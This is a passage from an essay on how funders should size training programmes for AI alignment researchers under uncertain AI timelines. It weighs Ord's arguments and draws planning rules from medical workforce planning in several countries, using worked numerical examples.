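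Nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful later, still matters when choosing what a doctoral student should study. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before the 2026 essay. A doctorate on the quirks of one current model could be out of date by the time the student graduates, while training in statistics or experimental design would probably still be useful.

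### The case for betting on short timelines

The best argument against Ord comes from a reader's comment on *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader agreed that timelines should be broad but thought most people should still work as if they were short. At the time, the reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. By the break-even rule, those odds mean a doctoral graduate would have to be about 1.9 times as productive as a convert.

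The reader had reasons besides those probabilities to think that work aimed at the near future does more good. Few people are doing it yet, and the world will have changed less by the time the work matters. The reader also thought that AI is more dangerous if it comes soon, so there is more harm to prevent, and that people think more clearly about events that are close.

These advantages can outweigh the chance of being late. Suppose the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the size of the field. If the field grows by 21% a year, it will be about 2.4 times larger after the four and a half extra years. That raises the break-even figure from 1.3 to 3.1 for a median 12 years away. Ord accepts that neglect can matter more than the risk of missing the deadline, and in this example it matters much more.

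The greater danger of an early arrival has a similar effect. Suppose again that the median is 12 years away and that only being ready in time matters, but that a researcher can do three times as much good if AI arrives within five years. There is a 22% chance that AI arrives when only the convert is ready, and a 75% chance that it arrives after both are ready. The convert is worth 3 × 0.22 + 0.75 = 1.41 and the student 0.75, so the student has to be 1.9 times as productive as the convert to be worth as much.

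Finally, the reader argued that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. In training, for example, someone who switches to alignment research in 2027 can still be working in 2038, with more than a decade of experience, whereas a student due to graduate in 2031 will have little more than a half-finished thesis to contribute if AI arrives in 2029. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* doubted that hurrying does so little harm. AI companies say that powerful AI may be close and that they must therefore be at the forefront to make it safe, and in the commenter's view they then speed up AI progress. A planner who quickly trains people for those companies should take into account that some of the trainees may speed it up too.

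### Are slow projects underrated?

Ord thinks governments and the wider public prepare too little for AI that arrives soon, but that people who already work on the risks of AI may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and be betting on it. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

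Ord's examples are impressive. Giving What We Can, which Ord and Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, has more than 10,000 members. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, because he feared AI would arrive first. He now meets people working on those risks who say the book inspired them.

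Ord picked all three examples knowing that they had succeeded. They also come from a period in which AI did not arrive early, but that is only weak evidence of how likely an early arrival was.

A bigger difficulty in applying them to training is that the gains are probably much smaller. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord says a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value to the risk that AI comes first, and that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. A book or an organisation can do that because it reaches thousands of people. A doctorate trains one person, and is unlikely to make the typical graduate ten times as productive as a convert. It could still be worth it for a student who will go on to found a research group, but a planner would have to identify that student in advance, and MATS's application data did not predict its fellows'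 performance very well.

Ord is more persuasive about the field as a whole. Different people can prepare for different dates, so no one has to prepare for all of them. Someone who can do useful work next year should do it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution should not give it up because AI might come first. Ord also warns against choosing a plan in order to avoid regret. A student who graduates a month after AI has taken over the research may feel foolish, but the doctorate could still have been the right choice given what the student knew at the start.

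How much slow work the field should do also depends on how much it does now, and people disagree about how much that is. Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought Ord was wrong that specialists already hedge strongly against early AI. The commenter knew of almost no research reports on how to solve AI problems other than alignment if AI came soon.

### Do researchers lose all their value on the date?

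Under the break-even rule, every researcher stops being useful when AI arrives. Whether that is right depends partly on which date the planner uses for AI's arrival. Mowshowitz distinguishes, among others, the date when AI takes over AI research, the date when people can no longer change what happens, and the date when AI is visibly in charge. Alignment research could lose its value at any of these dates. If people lose control before AI can do all the research, researchers will still have jobs, but their work will come too late.

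Ord's definition of transformative AI also combines events that may be years apart. One commenter on LessWrong thought AI might double the pace of technological progress years before it could take over the world. Another replied that a gap that long was unlikely, because by then so many AI systems would be improving AI that the remaining abilities would soon follow. Ord admits that the definition is vague but defends it as an estimate of when people need to have solved alignment. A more exact milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, would be easier to check, but a planner would still have to guess how far it was from the deadline for solving alignment.

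Even a superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily make human researchers useless. Lifland and colleagues define it roughly as an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. But a company could have both, and the people might still add something by choosing problems or checking results.

Ord expects a delay between superintelligence and competence in senior jobs. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still lacks experience, contacts and other people's trust, and guesses that catching up could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Alignment research is probably near the short end of that range, because an AI system can run thousands of alignment experiments in a week, whereas running a large company may require having lived through a recession. Earning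 trust could take longer, since people may hesitate to let AI systems judge whether AI systems are safe.

The choice between fast and slow training changes little if researchers stay useful for a short time after AI arrives. If the median arrival date is four years away and researchers remain fully useful for two years after that, the break-even figure falls only from 2.2 to 2.1, because the extra two years help the convert almost as much as the student.

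A small amount of lasting usefulness matters more. If researchers keep 10% of their productivity after AI arrives, until their careers end 40 years from now, the figure falls from 2.2 to 1.5, and at 20% it falls to 1.4. Most of the value then comes from the decades after AI arrives, and a doctorate takes up only a few of those years. This doesn't strengthen the case for a doctorate if the alignment problem has been solved by then, or if people have lost control of AI.

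Nobody knows whether 10% is too high or too low. It is also an average, so it could mean that every researcher does a tenth as much as before, or that one in ten still has plenty to do and the other nine have nothing. In the second case, it matters whether a doctorate makes someone more likely to be among those who still have work. It might if that work is judging research done by AI, but four and a half extra years of working with AI systems might prepare a convert just as well.

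## Planning rules that tolerate forecasting errors

Some forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI by about two years within eight months, so a plan for training alignment researchers will almost certainly start from a wrong forecast. The usual alternative to long-term planning is to adjust training numbers only after a shortage or surplus appears. According to Healthy Debate, a Canadian health magazine, Ontario has always set its number of medical students this way, raising enrolment after shortages and cutting it after surpluses.

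### Is a plan better than drift?

Planning matters most when training is slow. Willis, Woodward and Cave (2013) point out in *Robust workforce planning for the English medical workforce* that a hospital consultant in England typically takes 15 years or more to train, so planners cannot quickly correct a mistake. A funder can correct a mistake in alignment fellowships with the next class, but mistakes in the supply of doctoral students, or of the senior researchers who supervise everyone else, take longer to correct.

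Another reason to plan is that pay signals arrive late, which drives the cobweb cycle. The engineering students Ryoo and Rosen studied partly allowed for the delay by looking ahead, but that is harder for newcomers to alignment because they cannot find out how many others are in training.

The third argument is that employers train too few people because rivals can hire them away, but some employers train people anyway. Between 2023 and 2025, Dutch employers trained 16.3% of new health-care psychologists without the usual public funding. The minister concluded that there was no market failure for those places and subtracted them from the number the government would fund. Anthropic likewise pays for its own fellows, so a donor who funded them might only save Anthropic money. The argument is stronger for nonprofits, which often lose people to better-paid jobs.

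All of this assumes that planning works better than not planning, but some plans have done harm. In 1955 a British committee led by Henry Willink warned of a surplus of doctors and recommended training fewer. It was wrong, partly because it misjudged how many doctors would leave and enter the country, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Doing right when you are wrong*.

Canada made a similar mistake in 1992, when provincial health ministers agreed to cut medical school entry by 10%. Marchildon and Di Matteo (2023), in *Physician workforce planning and the health spending cycle*, explain that the ministers expected the recession and weak public finances to last for years. Prosperity returned by the late 1990s, and health spending per head, after inflation, went from falling by 0.3% a year to growing by 4%. The provinces began admitting more students in the early 2000s, but a new student takes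 at least six years to become a practising doctor, and the number of doctors per head stayed almost flat until 2006. The report that inspired the cut had made more than 50 recommendations, including changes to how doctors worked and were paid, but the ministers carried out few of them besides the cuts.

The best evidence for planning comes from the Netherlands, which recentralised planning of the supply of doctors in 1999. Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden (2012), in *Ten years of health workforce planning in the Netherlands*, report that experts put the unmet demand for general practitioners (GPs) at 5% in 2000 and close to zero in 2010. In 2010 there were only 1.7 vacancies for every 100 GPs. But the researchers work at the institute that runs the planning model, and nobody knows what would have happened without the planning.

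Dutch specialists have done less well. Slenter (2014), presenting the work of the advisory body that makes the plans, listed ending the cycle of surplus and shortage among its strengths. Eight years later, the federation of Dutch university hospitals was looking for ways to deal with a surplus of newly qualified specialists, especially in orthopaedics, surgery, internal medicine and cardiology (NFU, 2022).

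The record does not show that planners can find the right number. Lopes, Almeida and Almada-Lobo (2015), in *Handling healthcare workforce planning with care*, reviewed more than 60 years of research and found no agreed method for doing so. The Canadian ministers erred by making a large cut based on one forecast and then taking about a decade to reverse it. The rules below are meant to keep mistakes small or reveal them early.

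### Count the people already in training

A hungry diner who keeps ordering meals until the first one arrives will end up with too many dinners. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; published as a journal article in 1989) uses this example to introduce an experiment on whether managers make the same mistake.

The experiment was a board game about selling beer. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and each orders from the next. Orders take several weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case a player owes but cannot deliver costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on, but only the retailer sees this, and the players may not discuss it.

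Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but factory orders peaked at an average of 32. Sterman estimated from the players' orders that, on average, they took account of only 34% of the beer already on its way. One factory manager ignored it completely and ordered two thirds of the stock shortfall three weeks in a row. That factory's stock, which had started at 12 cases, later reached 69.

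Most players blamed the customers. Asked to sketch what customers had ordered, they drew a boom followed by a collapse. Sterman argues that a manager who ignores pending orders would order too much even with a perfect forecast. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that orders still swung when every player knew the pattern of demand in advance.

A funder has more time to think than someone playing a 90-minute game, and Sterman doubts that real managers forget their own orders. In real markets, though, each competitor knows only its own orders, and alignment has the same problem. MATS knows how many fellows it has, but no funder knows how many people are training across all the fellowships and doctoral programmes.

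In the earlier example of a field with a four-year training lag, ignoring everyone in training eventually led to a surplus of 145 people. If the field's planners had known that 300 trainees (three classes of 100) was normal, and had subtracted any beyond that from the shortage, the surplus would have been at most 17. If they had given trainees only 34% of their proper weight, as Sterman's average player did, it would have peaked at 86.

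The largest funder is best placed to keep this count, since it can ask every programme it supports how many people are in training and when they will finish. Answering would take each programme perhaps a few days a year. The count will be too high if the funder counts someone in two fellowships twice or assumes that every trainee will become a researcher.

### Revise the number on a fixed date

The Capaciteitsorgaan, a Dutch advisory body, belongs to the medical profession, the training institutes and the health insurers. About every three years it advises the government on how many people should start each kind of medical training, looking 12 to 18 years ahead. The government then decides how many training places to pay for.

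The advice depends heavily on what the planners include. For the round based on 2009 data, they made several calculations of how many people should start GP training each year, when the actual number was 614:

| Changes included | Recommended places a year |
|---|---|
| Size and age of the population | 476 |
| Also disease, patients' expectations and ways of working | 929 |
| Also other staff taking over some of the GPs' work | 732 |

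The members also want different things. Insurers like a small surplus of doctors because competition may lower prices, professional organisations want less competition, and training institutes want steady numbers. With a fixed date, they at least have to agree on a number, and they can change it three years later. In 2013, for example, the body advised reducing medical school admissions to their 2010 level after some earlier concerns did not materialise, according to the OECD (2016).

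Revisions can stall, as in the latest round. In December 2025 the body recommended 3,330 medical students a year, up from its long-standing advice of 2,850. The extra places would cost €97.7 million a year, and the minister had not agreed to them by May 2026, according to a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Arbeidsmarktbeleid en opleidingen zorgsector* (2026).

Van Greuningen and colleagues recommend that Dutch planners make long projections and repeat them often, even though five-year projections were much more accurate. Correcting an imbalance within five years would require huge changes in intake that training institutions could not manage.

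Alignment funders could review fellowships every year, since each class finishes before the next review. To protect programmes from sudden swings, a funder could promise not to change the number of places by more than, say, 25% a year. This limit would also slow growth, since a programme expanding by 25% a year would take just over three years to double. A laboratory could follow the same rule for its own fellowship more easily because it also controls the hiring.

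A fixed review date works badly when something important changes between reviews. Slenter listed new laws, new professions and new habits as things that weaken planning so far ahead. The 2025 Dutch plan left out the effects of new technology because nobody could estimate them yet. Murray (2012), in *Do available predictions of future medical workforce requirements provide a sensible basis*, criticised an Australian projection for the same omission and called its picture of future demand "pickled 2009". In alignment, automation may be the most important factor in the calculation. A funder should therefore say in advance what would bring the review forward, such as AI agents matching fellows on most of their projects.

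### Break training into short, useful stages

Dutch doctors who specialise in public health train in two stages of two years each. After the first stage they can register and work, for example as doctors for young people, and some later return for the second. If the country needs fewer full specialists than forecast, those who stop after the first stage still have a profession.

A fellowship followed by an optional extension and a residency works in much the same way. The funder and the fellow can both reconsider at each stage, using newer information about jobs and AI. Programmes can reduce the loss from stopping early by teaching skills that are useful elsewhere, such as statistics, experimental design and software engineering.

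Programmes and laboratories would have to design these stages, and funders would pay for most of them. The main drawback is that people would have to apply again for each stage. Someone who spends two months applying for each of three stages loses half a year of research or training.

A training stage also fails if the next stage is too small to take the people who finish it. The number of Australian medical graduates was due to rise from 1,503 in 2004 to 3,750 in 2014, and in 2012 Murray was still calling for urgent decisions about where they would train next. The Royal College of Physicians' *Specialty places must be a focus* similarly criticises England's long-term workforce plan for not modelling how many specialist training places the country would need. Before doubling the number of fellowships, a funder should find out how many extensions and junior posts will be available.

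Skills that are useful elsewhere also make it easier for people to leave a field. The number of Dutch health-care psychologists rose by 48% between 2018 and 2022, but many moved from mental health institutions to private practice. The minister therefore doubted that training more of them would help the institutions treat the most difficult cases. Alignment fellows may similarly leave for jobs making AI more capable. A funder has to weigh that loss against the benefit of transferable skills to fellows who cannot find alignment work.

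### Find supervisors before offering places

In its 2025 advice, the Dutch body explicitly considered for the first time whether training institutions and supervisors could handle the increases it recommended. An alignment funder can go further by paying only for places that already have a named mentor. If each mentor takes three fellows, 100 places require about 33 mentors and 200 require about 67.

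At the earlier estimate of at least $14,000 of mentors' time per fellow, 100 fellows would use at least $1.4 million. A laboratory that lends its senior staff as mentors absorbs an equal loss in research unless a donor compensates it.

This rule will not help if something else limits the programme. The Netherlands, for instance, has enough capacity to train specialists in elderly care, but too few doctors want to enter the field, and the government accepted fewer places. Waiting for new supervisors can also take too long, because they may need years of experience. A funder who expects advanced AI very soon may prefer to start with less supervision and accept that fewer fellows will become independent.

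### Keep promises to people who have started

A funder can combine multi-year commitments with yearly reviews by guaranteeing support to everyone who has started and reviewing only the number of new trainees. It can then stop expanding without taking a stipend away from someone halfway through training.

A funder that guarantees posts for more than one year needs a reserve. Suppose a funder that relies on a donor's AI shares gives 100 researchers two-year posts at $200,000 a year each. It pays $20 million in the first year and should keep the other $20 million in cash or safe bonds. If the shares would have earned 10% more than the reserve, the funder gives up $2 million in returns, but the researchers keep their jobs for the second year even if the shares lose 80% of their value.

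Public planners often lack protected funding. Canada cut training during a recession, and its federal government later cut cash payments to the provinces by 30%. The Dutch government plans to save €110 million a year on specialist training from 2029, although its advisers had just recommended 99 more places. A private funder can set money aside more easily than a government can.

A laboratory can make the same promise to its fellows, but may struggle to keep it in an AI crash, when its own income would fall. Reserves also run out if the crash lasts longer than the commitments. If AI takes over the promised work, the guaranteed funding could be wasted. The funder could limit that waste by guaranteeing the researcher's salary and allowing the project to change.

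### Expand when employers cannot find people

Dutch planners judge whether the number of GPs is right partly by counting vacancies and asking whether new GPs can find the kind of practice they want. Alignment funders could use the time employers take to fill junior posts and the share of fellows who have found research jobs six months after finishing. The two signals are most useful together:

| | Most fellows find jobs | Many fellows do not |
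|---|---|---|
| Junior posts take long to fill | Add places | Find out which skills or experience fellows lack |
| Junior posts fill quickly | Keep the present number | Reduce the number of places |

Employers would have to report when they open and fill each post, and programmes would have to keep track of their former fellows. Collecting this information costs little compared with training people for jobs that do not exist. Laboratories may be reluctant to reveal their hiring, but they could send the figures to someone who publishes only totals.

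The signals have weaknesses. A post can stay open because the pay is too low or the employer is too demanding. A programme that loses money when its fellows fail to find jobs may start choosing people who would have found jobs anyway, or count another fellowship as a job.

The signals are enough to plan short fellowships. For longer programs, the funder also has to subtract the people already in training, or following this rule will lead to the kind of drift seen in Ontario.

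### 200 places at once, or 100 and a review

English medical planners describe several possible futures rather than settling on one forecast. They test each policy in all of these futures and choose the one that copes best with unexpected change, as Fully Fledged Foresight's *The R&D team shares its knowledge of best practice* (2015) explains. The futures have to cover a wide enough range. In 2018, England had fewer adult nurses than in the worst case of national plans made three years earlier.

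Suppose a funder can pay for 200 fellowship places. It can offer all of them this year, or offer 100, see what happens, and decide about the rest next year. Every number below is an assumption:

- Graduates will find 200 posts if demand is high, 120 if it is middling and 40 if it is low.
- Each of these levels of demand has a one in three chance.
- A place costs $60,000, which is roughly Kidd's figure for an additional MATS fellow plus the mentor's time.
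- Every graduate can do the work, and an unfilled post stays open for a year.
- At the review, the funder knows how many posts are still open and pays for exactly that many more places.

| Demand | Graduates without a post, 200 at once | Graduates without a post, 100 and a review | Posts filled a year later because of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (200 posts) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Middle (120 posts) | 80 | 0 | 20 |
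| Low (40 posts) | 160 | 60 | 0 |

On average, the review avoids 60 unnecessary places, saving $3.6 million, but delays 40 researchers by a year. It is therefore worthwhile if a year of a new researcher's work, minus the cost of employing them, is worth less than $90,000. A funder who thinks the next few years will be decisive might value that year of work far more highly, and would then do better to offer all 200 places at once.

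The break-even value also depends on the probability of each level of demand. It falls to $49,000 if high demand has a 50% chance and the other two levels have 25% each, and rises to $140,000 if low demand has the 50% chance instead. Counting the fellows' own losses strengthens the case for the review. Assuming each graduate without a post has lost $40,000 in time and earnings, the break-even value in the original example rises from $90,000 to $150,000.

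The funder needs to know how many posts are open, as well as how many graduates found one. All of the first 100 graduates find work whether demand is high or middling, so the funder cannot tell from their success whether there is room for 20 more or 100 more. A funder who repeated the 100 places after a good result would leave 80 people without posts if demand were middling. In this example, knowing the number of open posts saves an average of $1.6 million. Laboratories could provide much of this information by reporting how many junior researchers they expect to hire.

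A shortage of supervisors would be another reason to start with 100 places. Suppose demand is high, but training 200 fellows at once stretches mentors so much that only 160 fellows become employable. The funder who offered all the places at once has 60 more researchers at work in the first year than one who started with 100, but 40 fewer in every later year. By the end of the third year, the slower plan has produced more research in total.

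None of this works as well for a four-year doctorate, because a funder supporting 100 new students a year would have taken on 400 before the first of them looked for a job.
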